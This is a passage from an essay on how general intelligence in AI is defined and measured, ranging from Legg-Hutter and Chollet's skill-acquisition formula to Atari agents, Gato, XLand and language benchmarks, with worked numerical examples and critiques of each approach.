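Nobody could build such a table, so the case is harmless in theory, but the difference between breadth and transfer reappears in any real test. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that a computer can only approach the measure's value in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. Any such test can use only a finite sample of environments, and once developers know the sample, it is a fixed task suite. Legg and Hutter describe the same problem with definitions of randomness. If a sequence counted as random whenever it passed a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all.

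Yudkowsky gave no formula for "efficient cross-domain optimization", but he addressed novelty more directly. He expected intelligent systems to do impressive things even when they face something they "haven't seen before" or the rules change slightly. He wrote that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. He also gave the example of a tiger, which can follow a person who runs, dodges or hides but has no defence against an armoured tank.

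These are examples of transfer, though only in the system-centric sense, since a chess program would pass if its designers had quietly prepared it for the changed rules. (On resource costs the two definitions differ, since Yudkowsky would divide a system's optimization power by the resources it used and Legg and Hutter leave them out.)

### How success falls with difficulty

An average also hides which tasks a system fails. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose looking at how success changes as tasks get harder. Write ψ(*h*) for the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that an agent solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under that curve. To find its spread, one also computes *M*, the area after multiplying each point on the curve by its difficulty:

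Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*, *M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

spread = √(2*M* − Ψ²), generality = 1 / spread

The three invented agents below face tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. Each agent solves half of the tasks, so all three have the same ordinary average.

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
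| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves nothing up to difficulty 5 and everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The idea is that any agent has limited resources and easy tasks take fewer of them, so an agent that solves hard tasks while failing easy ones has probably specialized. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example in which two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks. One fails two tasks completely, but it handles the easy items well and fails mainly on harder ones. The other gets every item of one particular kind wrong, whatever its difficulty, although its fairly even scores across tasks make it look more general.

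The measure can also identify specialists in real data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles that involve continuing a series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series but failed simple ones that followed another pattern. On a different test, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. Generality in this sense depends on the collection of tasks, so an agent's generality may vary greatly from one collection to another.

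Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' definition of generality is a refinement of breadth. They distinguish actual generality, which concerns skills an agent already has, from potential generality, its capacity to acquire new ones. They argue that their formulas could measure both, but their experiments cover only actual generality. To measure potential generality, testers would need tasks that consist of learning something, and would have to grade the difficulty by how much help and prior skill the learning requires. They call this a research programme for the years to come.

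The measure suggests one way to predict performance on new tasks. A perfectly general agent that solves one task also solves every easier one, so the difficulty of a new task would be enough to tell whether the agent can do it. But this works only if the new task belongs with the old ones and someone can rate its difficulty on the same scale. For letter series, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had a scale based on computational complexity. It is much less clear how to compare the difficulty of planning a staff rota with that of solving a chess problem, especially for a system that has practised one extensively and the other not at all.

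### Generality as multi-task performance

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want evaluators to measure how generally language models perform instead of asking whether they are intelligent. They show that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, are not always the ones users prefer or the ones that do better at practical tasks. They take this as evidence against intelligence tests. It is weaker evidence if the puzzles measure transfer, because a model can be better at transfer without being better across known tasks. Like Thomson, they also argue that scores on different tasks could be correlated because the tasks make overlapping demands, even if there is no general ability.

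The paper defines the generality of a model as its expected score on a task drawn at random from a distribution *Q*. It contrasts this with "stability", the assumption that a fixed set of tasks remains representative, and with "realism", the assumption that a hidden property called intelligence explains the scores. A footnote adds that generality here means performance across environments, not generalization in the sense of learning theory. The definition leaves out what a system or its developers have already encountered. It therefore measures breadth if *Q* is full of familiar tasks, and measures transfer only if evaluators take *Q* from domains that were new to the system and its developers, and fix the amount of practice.

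Dhar and colleagues illustrate their view with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The stability engineer prepares a robot for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo, which it has never seen. The realism engineer assumes a hidden "athletic intelligence" and also fails. The generality engineer's robot succeeds at all three sports, which Dhar and colleagues attribute to a representation that "transfers flexibly".

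However, the generality engineer optimized the robot for all three sports, including polo, so the comparison shows only that preparing a robot for polo helps it play polo. In a fair test of transfer, both engineers would prepare their robots for handball and badminton, and the robots would then play polo without warning. But both engineers would then have the same two sports to prepare for, and the definition of generality doesn't imply that either robot would play polo better. The case against the realism engineer is also weak. Dhar and colleagues claim that no finite set of numbers could capture the conflicting demands of the three sports, but in their formula, three numbers, one for each sport, could reproduce any robot's scores exactly.

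A similar problem affects their formula for generality across difficulties, which they say follows Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. It measures spread by how far the difficulties of the tasks an agent solves lie from their average. It therefore gives the same generality, about 0.31, to the agents in the table that solve only the easier half or only the harder half of the tasks. An agent that solved every task up to difficulty 10 would score lower, at about 0.11.

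Dhar and colleagues also extend Baxter's approach with a theorem. It is meant to bound how far a model's average result on *n* tasks from *Q*, with *m* examples of each, may lie from its true average over *Q*. Part of the uncertainty comes from having few examples of each task and shrinks roughly as 1/√*m*, while the rest comes from having few tasks and shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*. Dhar and colleagues derive both terms correctly, but their final bound replaces them with a single term that shrinks as 1/√(*nm*), and they don't explain why.

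With 100 tasks and 10,000 examples of each, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the two terms add up to 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, while the final bound gives 0.001. More examples of each task cannot reduce the 0.1, because it reflects how much one task in *Q* may differ from another. For example, a million badminton rallies would show very precisely how well a robot plays badminton, but would not reduce the uncertainty about how well it plays polo.

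Under the corrected bound, testing on many tasks is still better than testing on one. As a random sample of tasks from *Q* grows, its average score becomes a better estimate for the rest of *Q*. The bound gives no estimate for a domain outside *Q*, however large the sample.

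## Game-playing agents, 2005 to 2026: mastering a suite and meeting a new game

Games are convenient for comparing breadth with transfer, because every game has a score and researchers can alter games or write new ones. The best-known suite consists of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In 2013, Marc Bellemare and colleagues released software for testing programs on these games, and most later work reports results on 57 of them. The program that plays, called an agent, receives the screen image and chooses joystick moves. It usually learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually favouring those that bring more reward, in this case points.

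Points in different games are not comparable, so researchers rescale each score:

human-normalized score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 per cent and a human tester's play gets 100. In Skiing, for example, random play scores −17,098, the human −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so a perfect run gets only 108 per cent. Other games allow much higher percentages. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that an agent called MuZero reached 27,469 per cent in Beam Rider. An agent with that score in Beam Rider and random-level scores in the other 56 games would average 482 per cent over the suite.

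To stop a few games from dominating, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also calculate an average in which no game counts for more than 100 per cent or less than 0. On that scale the lopsided agent would get less than 2 per cent. The choice of average also changes the order of three real agents, all from the company DeepMind:

| | MuZero | R2D2 | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5,662% | 4,622% | 4,766% |
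| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 89.9% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Games above the human baseline | 51 | 52 | 57 |

MuZero has the highest mean although it plays Venture no better than chance.

### From DQN to Agent57

DeepMind's DQN, published in *Nature* in 2015, was the first algorithm to reach human-level play in a large number of Atari games. It exceeded 75 per cent of the human tester's score in 29 of 49 games. The games that took agents longest to master were hard because of how they give rewards. Some, such as Montezuma's Revenge, can require hundreds of correct actions before the first reward. Others give rewards late, as in Skiing, where the penalty for a missed gate comes only at the end of the run.

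Agent57 deals with the first problem by giving itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learns 32 styles of play that differ in how much weight they give this bonus and how far into the future they count rewards. A controller favors the styles that have recently scored well. In Skiing, the controller soon settles on counting rewards far into the future. When the researchers held R2D2, an older agent, to that same setting, it beat the human at Skiing but became unstable across the whole suite.

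Agent57 was the first agent of its kind to beat the human baseline in all 57 games. It needed 5 billion frames of play to pass the human baseline in 51 games and 78 billion in Skiing, or about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. Its successor learned much faster. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that the newer agent scored 861,781 points in Asterix after 200 million frames, against 763,477 for Agent57 after 90 billion. The comparison is less favorable in Alien, where the newer agent had only a third of Agent57's final score even after a billion frames. Chollet objected to judging intelligence by game scores at all, because with unlimited training data developers can "buy" as much skill as they like.

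DeepMind trained Agent57 afresh on each game. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) explains that the suite tests whether one learning algorithm can do well on many games, and that getting one agent to play several is harder. Agent57's training method therefore covers 57 games, but each trained network covers only one. Adding a program that recognizes the game and selects the matching network would only produce another switchboard.

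The method's breadth is still an achievement. Nobody gave it rules or tactics for particular games, so it would probably learn a 58th Atari game too. But its developers knew the suite and tested their improvements on ten games they had chosen as challenging. The results on the 57 games are good evidence about similar games but much weaker evidence about anything else.

### Small changes to a mastered game

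Several experiments tested whether a network trained on a single game understood that game by changing something that would hardly trouble a person. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent until it averaged 302 points, then altered the background without changing how the ball or paddle behaved. The agent scored 3 with an extra rectangle on the screen, 2 with green lines, and 0 with a moving square or diagonal lines. Further training on the altered game took at least as long as training a new network from scratch.

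Gamrian and Goldberg then trained a second network to turn each altered picture back into an ordinary Breakout picture. When the original agent played from these translated pictures, it scored between 300 and 362. The agent had evidently kept its skill at the game but lost the ability to recognize when to use it.

Other changes affected the play itself. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) moved the paddle up by a few pixels, and an agent trained on the standard game then averaged 0.6 points. Their own system, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects and uses those rules to plan, averaged 41.4. They did not record the first agent's score on the standard game, so the size of the drop is unknown. Their system also started from a list of objects and their positions. When the first agent received this information too, its average rose only to 11.1.

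In the game Amidar, the player earns points by travelling along every line of a grid. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started a trained agent with one line already filled in, which put it slightly closer to finishing. The agent's reward fell by about a factor of ten.

Farebrother and colleagues tested DQN on variations that the original Atari programmers had built into their games, so the changes were not designed to fool the agent. They trained DQN on the default version of each game, then compared its score on a variation with that of a DQN trained on that variation from the start. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, faster and heavier traffic cut the score to 0.2, against 4.8 for the agent trained on that version. In one version of Space Invaders, the scores were 259 and 754. The relative gap was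 smaller in a version of Breakout with hidden bricks, at 43 against 68. Some of what DQN learned carried over, but the amount varied greatly between changes that look equally minor to a person.

All of these agents predate Agent57, and better training methods may reduce the damage. But the high scores on the original games did not reveal it, because the suite tested agents on the same games they had trained on.

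### How many levels does an agent need?

One remedy is to train on more variety. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. They gave every agent the same amount of play and varied only the number of different levels. The figures are the percentage of levels completed:

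| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Shallower network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 67 |
| 500 | 99 | 80 | 71 |
| 4,000 | 98 | 96 | 78 |
| 16,000 | 98 | 98 | 88 |
| Unlimited | 98 | 98 | 90 |

The deeper network scored equally well on its training levels whether it had trained on 100 levels or 16,000, so those scores can't be used to predict how it would do on new levels. It needed about 4,000 training levels before it did almost as well on new levels as on old ones. In a maze game, agents needed about 64,000.

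The same laboratory, OpenAI, then built Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap, and that larger networks generalized better. The researchers also imitated the Atari set-up by training agents on one fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but a test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

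A person who has finished ten levels of a platform game can usually make a decent attempt at the eleventh, so networks that need thousands of levels learn slowly by human standards. But the person had seen coins, ladders and pits before, while these networks started with no prior knowledge.

New CoinRun levels are new items within a known task. Baxter's theorem suggests why succeeding on them becomes easier with enough examples, since the old and new levels come from the same generator. According to Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, a study of several other games tested agents on levels designed by people instead of a generator, and found that success depended strongly on which generator had supplied the training levels.

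### Contests with hidden games

Some contests hide whole games from the entrants. The oldest, General Game Playing, began in 2005. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes it as a test of decisions under unseen formal rules. Entrants know the language the organizers use for the rules, but not the games. Their programs receive the full rules just before play starts and must play without human help.

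CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the contest in 2007 and 2008. It simulated large numbers of games from the current position and favoured the moves that led to good results. This method works for any game a program can simulate, so its developers did not need to prepare it for the games in the contest. Those games were new to both the program and its developers, but the program had little to discover because it could work out from the rules exactly what each move would do. By contrast, ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 test, gives no instructions. Winning the contest also does not show how well a program played by human standards, because the contest ranks programs against each other.

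The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), which started in 2014, applied the idea to arcade-style games. Entrants could practise on public games, but the final ranking used ten hidden ones. In the main track, programs were not given the rules but could use a simulator to see where a move would lead, and had 40 milliseconds to choose each move. The first winner won 256 of its 500 plays. The organizers later added a track where programs had no simulator and had to learn by playing. Entries there did much worse, showing that much of the earlier success with unseen games had depended on access to a perfect model of them.

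The Animal-AI Olympics of 2019 borrowed its tests from research on animal minds, such as finding food behind a barrier or remembering where the food went. Entrants could design their own training with a simulated arena and the objects that could appear in it, but the organizers kept the tests secret. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues point out that generalization was more plausible because all the tests used a single environment with the same physics. Even so, when Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave a selection of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten, the children clearly outperformed the two best entries. The programs matched the children at basic navigation but did worse on tasks such as taking a detour or keeping track of a hidden object.

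A 2020 contest based on Procgen tested learning methods instead of finished agents. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes how the organizers added four hidden games to the 16 public ones and ran each entrant's training code on the hidden games, so a method had to learn a game its authors had never seen. This is close to measuring transfer with a fixed amount of experience, although the result reflects the generality of the method rather than of a trained agent, as it does with Agent57.

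### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

Agent57 left open whether one network could do many different tasks. DeepMind showed that one could in 2022 with Gato, which Scott Reed and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent*. With a single set of weights, Gato played Atari games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It learned mostly by imitating recorded behaviour, much of it from specialist agents that had each mastered one task.

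Gato scored at least 50 on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, or about three quarters, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 100. That is very broad for one network, although the threshold is generous. On Atari, it matched or beat the average human score in 23 games, fewer than half of those it had trained on.

To test transfer, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training data: swinging up a pole on a cart, a simulated assembly job, collecting apples in a 3D world, and the Atari game Boxing. They wanted to show Gato a demonstration in its prompt and let it continue, but its memory was too short, so they trained it further on demonstrations of each new task. Earlier training helped with some of the tasks but gave no advantage in Boxing, even though the training data had included dozens of other Atari games. They thought this might be because Atari pictures look so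 unlike the rest of the data.

All four tasks also came from families that Gato had been trained on, and it could do them only after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Gato combined the specialists' skills in one network, without needing to select a different one for each task. This made it far broader than any single Agent57 network, but there was only modest evidence that this breadth helped it learn unfamiliar tasks more easily.

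### Agents trained to adapt

A different approach is to keep giving agents new games during training. In 2021 DeepMind presented XLand, a 3D world in which software generates the landscape, the objects and the goals. A goal might be to stand near a purple sphere or to keep an opponent away from a cube. Each agent played about 700,000 different games, and DeepMind then tested it on games excluded from training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Without further training, the agents earned at least some reward on almost every generated test where that was possible.

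Those agents knew the goal from the start. AdA (2023) also had to discover hidden rules, such as which two objects would combine to make a third. It had several attempts at each task, and training rewarded it for doing well across all of them, so it could earn more by exploring early and using the findings later. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so all improvement came from its memory of previous attempts. On tasks written by hand, it improved about as fast as human players did.

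Gato needed retraining for a new task, whereas AdA adapted by itself within minutes, so in that respect AdA is much closer to the office newcomer who learned to write a rota. But Gato could caption a photograph, while AdA could do nothing outside its simulated world, XLand, where the controls, the physics and the general form of the rules never changed. Whether AdA's test games count as new domains depends on how finely one divides XLand, but they are easier to prepare for than a game by another designer.

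### Commercial games in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's SIMA agents play commercial 3D games from the screen, with a keyboard and mouse, and follow instructions in ordinary language. *SIMA 2* (2025) treats better results on new tasks in familiar games as evidence of a more capable agent. To test whether the agent is also more general, it uses two games that the agent had not trained on, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and a research version of *Minecraft*. SIMA 2 clearly outperformed SIMA 1 in both, and completed non-trivial tasks where SIMA 1 struggled. Its developers suggest that its first efforts are approaching those of a person new to these games.

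*Minecraft* is a weak test of how SIMA 2 handles an unfamiliar game. The agent is built on Gemini, a foundation model, and people have written an enormous amount about *Minecraft* online, so it may have a good idea of how to make a pickaxe without ever having played. *ASKA* is a better test because it is less famous, but it shares much with other survival games. The result still has some value, since human players bring the same kind of background knowledge, but it is hard to tell how much the agent worked out in the new game and how much it already knew.

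*NitroGen* (2026) took an approach closer to Gato's. It trained a model to imitate players' actions, which were extracted automatically from 40,000 hours of gameplay video covering more than 1,000 games. In unseen games, the model improved success rates by up to 52 per cent relative to models trained from scratch. A gain of that size would raise a success rate of 25 per cent to 38 per cent. Broad training therefore helped with new games, which Gato's result in Boxing had left in doubt. But the figure is a best case, and it measures the benefit of prior training, not how well the model plays an unfamiliar game.

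General-purpose models also play games without game-specific training. *GameWorld* (2026) tested 13 of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 170 tasks in 34 games. The games paused while a model decided what to do, so slow models were not penalized, and each task allowed at most 100 actions. According to the 2026 survey, agents scored below both human participants under these conditions, and scores are sensitive to the harness, the software around the model that handles its memory, tools and actions. A good result with an elaborate harness may partly reflect preparation by the people who built it.

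*AI GameStore* (2026) proposes drawing tests from the endless set of games that people could design and others could enjoy, rather than from a fixed list. It contrasts this approach with Legg and Hutter's measure, which weights all computable games and puts most of the weight on games that nobody would want to play. The proposal gives a concrete answer to which unseen domains should count. It also favours models trained on human culture, since new games for people tend to reuse ideas from old ones. The paper describes its own implementation as a very small first step.

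## Chollet's 2019 definition: intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet mainly argues that developers can give a program skill at a task without making it intelligent. They can write what they know about the task into the program, or supply so much training data that it hardly ever meets a situation unlike those it has seen. Chollet concludes that no score on a known task shows intelligence, unless the task itself consists of learning new tasks.

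One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. According to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, a reader's commentary on the paper, the system needed 45,000 years of game time, while professional players have had less than ten years. It beat human players at first, but they could beat it after a few days of practice.

Testing a system on more known tasks does not provide a different kind of evidence, because developers can prepare the system for each one. A longer list only requires more preparation. Baxter's theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that the system has limited freedom to fit each task separately.

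### Four levels of generalization

Chollet grades systems by how much novelty they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation does not generalize at all, because the game contains no situation it has not accounted for. Local generalization means handling new items of a known task, as when a program trained on photographs of cats and dogs recognizes a cat in a new photograph. Broad generalization means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee, as a household robot would if it could make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks, in many domains, that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before. Chollet's only examples of it are living things, especially humans.

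These levels describe how different a new situation is. Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. The program that recognizes the cat shows only system-centric generalization, because its developers knew what kind of picture to expect. A program that plays a secret game well in the General Game Playing contest shows developer-aware generalization. Chollet asks for the developer-aware kind, because otherwise a tester may credit the system with its developers' foresight.

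### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalizing. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests based on his paper, still uses this definition and describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match humans' learning efficiency.

In section II.2 of the paper, the definition becomes:

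Intelligence = average over all tasks *T* in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × GD / (*P* + *E*)]

The scope is the set of tasks on which the evaluator wants to judge the system. θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at a task, and ω, the task value, is a weight that makes skill at different tasks comparable. A curriculum *C* is the sequence of situations and feedback that the system meets in training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that learns only from ideal lessons gets little credit. (A second version of the formula uses the highest skill the system can reach instead of a fixed θ.)

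The remaining terms measure information. *H*(*x*), the algorithmic complexity of *x*, is the length in bits of its shortest program, as in Legg and Hutter's weights, and *H*(*x* | *y*) is that length when the program can use *y* as input. If *S* is the shortest program that performs the task at level θ, then:

GD = *H*(*S* | simplest training solution, system at the start) / *H*(*S*)

*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | system at the start)] / *H*(*S*)

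*E* = Σ [*H*(*S* | system now) − *H*(*S* | system now, new data)] / *H*(*S*), over all steps of training

GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that is missing from both the initial system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. For example, a staff rota rule that works in every practice week may fail in the first week with a public holiday. *P* is priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before training. *E* is experience, which includes only task-relevant information that the system does not already have. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb and has to see again counts twice.

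Suppose the shortest good solution to the office's rota problem is 1,000 bits long, and two systems both reach the required skill. One is a specialized rota program whose makers built in 700 of those bits, but it learns slowly and has to see the other 300 three times. The other is the newcomer, who starts with 200 bits and learns the remaining 800 after seeing them once. In both cases the simplest training solution contains half of what the system lacked at the start, and ω, θ and *p*(*C*) are all 1.

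| | Newcomer | Rota program |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (*P*) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Experience (*E*) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| GD / (*P* + *E*) | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The two systems would score equally on a test of skill, but the newcomer scores about four times as high on Chollet's formula. If the makers had built all 1,000 bits into the rota program, GD and the program's score would both be 0, however good its rotas were.

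Yudkowsky's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization" leaves unclear whether the programmers' work counts as a resource used. Chollet's formula counts the knowledge they put in as priors. It leaves out time, energy and computing power, although Chollet mentions them as possible additions. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a version for living things that includes energy, time and the resources used in development, along with how well the organism keeps itself alive while it learns.

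### Why nobody can calculate the score

No general method can find the shortest program that does a job. To be sure that a 1,000-bit program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will ever finish. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no computable function can even approximate the true lengths to within a fixed distance.

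The lengths also depend on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this, because translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. But generalization difficulty is a ratio, and adding the same number to the top and bottom changes it. In Gurevich's example, a task's difficulty is 1/100 in one language. In another language, where every length is a million bits greater, the difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

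An evaluator could avoid that problem by always using the same simple language with little built-in knowledge, which Gurevich accepts in principle. Comparisons between systems may also be less sensitive to the choice of language than the scores are. If every length in the rota example were a million bits greater, the newcomer would still lead, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4.3.

Gurevich doubts that Chollet's approach depends on this mathematics. Testers can try to hold priors and experience equal instead of calculating them. They can give every system the same few examples of an unfamiliar task, and choose tasks that need only core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire soon after. Chollet designed his ARC puzzles this way. Gurevich cites psychologists who divide core knowledge into systems for objects, actions, number and space, and perhaps a fifth for social partners.

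*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. The formula does not have this limitation, because its scope can include any task. But it cannot be calculated, so in practice the definition is only as broad as the tests people build from it.

### The learner or the finished system

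Chollet distinguishes between a learning system and the program it produces to do a task, and his formula rates the learning system. A chess network that no longer changes is one of these programs, so its skill is evidence about the procedure that trained it.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that Chollet's definition departs too far from what people mean by intelligence. Studies find that children learn better than adults, so the definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. It would also imply that some machines are far more intelligent than humans, because they can memorize hundreds of thousands of items in a short time.

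The point about memorization doesn't apply to Chollet's definition, because recalling stored items involves almost no generalization and would score close to zero. Chen also describes the definition as assuming unlimited data, but Chollet's complaint was that unlimited data can hide a lack of intelligence. The objection about children is harder to dismiss. Adults often learn faster because they already know more, and the formula discounts that advantage, so it could well rank a child above a professor. People seem to use the word "intelligence" for both fluid and crystallized ability, and Chollet's definition deliberately excludes crystallized ability.

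Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. Suppose one student reaches 90 per cent in ten hours and 99 per cent in a hundred, while another reaches 90 per cent in twenty hours and 99 per cent in forty. The first learns more efficiently if the target is 90 per cent, and the second if it is 99. Chollet's formula can handle this case because it includes the threshold θ, but any comparison of the students' efficiency has to specify a level of skill.

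With foundation models, the learner could be either the training procedure or the released model, which can still learn from its prompt. Someone deciding whether to use or fear the released model will care more about how well that model learns. They will also care about the skills it already has, which don't raise its score under the formula.

### Training data and evolution

The training data count as experience if the learner is the training procedure, and as priors if the learner is the released model. The formula adds priors (*P*) and experience (*E*), so relevant information from the training text increases the total either way. The increase is larger when the text counts as experience, because *E* also includes information that the training procedure received but did not retain.

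A more basic objection is that comparing a person with an untrained network is unfair, because evolution amounts to an immense "pretraining" phase for humans. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) discusses this argument and agrees that people begin most new tasks from a much richer starting point. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) suggests that training a network from scratch may be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept.

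Evolution may mostly pass on a readiness to learn. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes simulations that kept evolution and learning separate. Evolution had no detectable effect on the networks' performance before they began to learn, but it made them learn about ten times as fast. This readiness may also differ in kind from a language model's. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) explains that human survival and reproduction favoured ways of learning from physical and social interaction. A language model's biases come from its design, its training text and goals such as predicting the next word.

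A fair comparison would also count people's inherited knowledge as priors. But the human genome has only about three billion letters, or less than a gigabyte at two bits each. It also cannot contain much about chess or contract law, because neither existed for nearly all of human evolution. A foundation model's training text, by contrast, may contain thousands of chess games and contracts. The analogy with evolution is therefore reasonable for general habits of learning but weak for knowledge of particular domains.

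### Are humans general?

Chollet wants to measure machines against people, although he concedes that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". The reader's commentary gives two examples of these limits. People are good at finding the shortest path that meets some conditions but terrible at finding the longest, even though the two problems are much the same for a computer. They also have an instinct for geometry in two and three dimensions but not in four.

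Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that "general in a limited sense" is a contradiction in terms. They think people are good only at the kinds of task that mattered for survival, and seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with computer programs that are not particularly hard to write.

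The example shows that human skill at chess has a low limit, but it is also evidence that humans are adaptable. Carlsen learned chess even though evolution did not prepare him for it. Many of the programs that beat him were designed for chess and cannot learn anything else.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it refutes only the claim that humans are universal. Intelligence can be general without being universal, just as someone can be physically fit without being able to survive on most planets. Chollet's formula avoids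 the dispute by requiring the evaluator to state a scope.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy cannot be good at infinitely many tasks, because each would get almost no energy. The argument applies to a system that must prepare for every task in advance, but a learner can spend its energy on the tasks it encounters.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They say that of the existing definitions, Chollet's is the closest to theirs, although they reject his word "general" and his use of humans as the standard. Their dispute with him is partly about vocabulary, since they and Chollet both rate learning above a list of existing skills.

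Replacing efficiency with speed brings back the problem Chollet was trying to solve. A system that already contains 95 per cent of a solution can acquire the rest quickly, so developers can increase speed by building in priors, just as they can increase skill. They can also increase speed by using more computers. OpenAI Five fit 45,000 years of play into a much shorter time by running many copies of the game at once, so it might look like a fast learner if judged by elapsed time. Goldfeder and colleagues do mention efficiency "under realistic resource constraints", but in stating their metric they do not specify which resources to count or how to adjust for what a system already knows.

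They also leave open what makes a task useful, suggesting economic value or social agreement as possibilities. They reject long lists of skills because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited, but a tester who measures speed of adaptation still has to choose which tasks to use.

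## Language test suites, 2018 to 2026: why high scores need not mean general ability

While Chollet argued for measuring how efficiently a system learns, most researchers who tested language models continued to use fixed task suites. When scores approached the maximum, they built a wider or harder suite. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018, combined nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models passed its human baseline within about a year. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with eight harder tasks, half of them question answering. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

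Later suites were much broader. MMLU (2020) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 44 per cent of the questions correctly that year, and GPT-4 about 86 per cent in 2023. BIG-bench (2022) gathered more than 200 tasks from hundreds of researchers.

### Can a finite suite stand for everything?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that suites like GLUE cannot cover everything, because any suite is finite, specific and tied to a context, and that adding more tasks doesn't change this. The paper compares them to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street picture book that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, but its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

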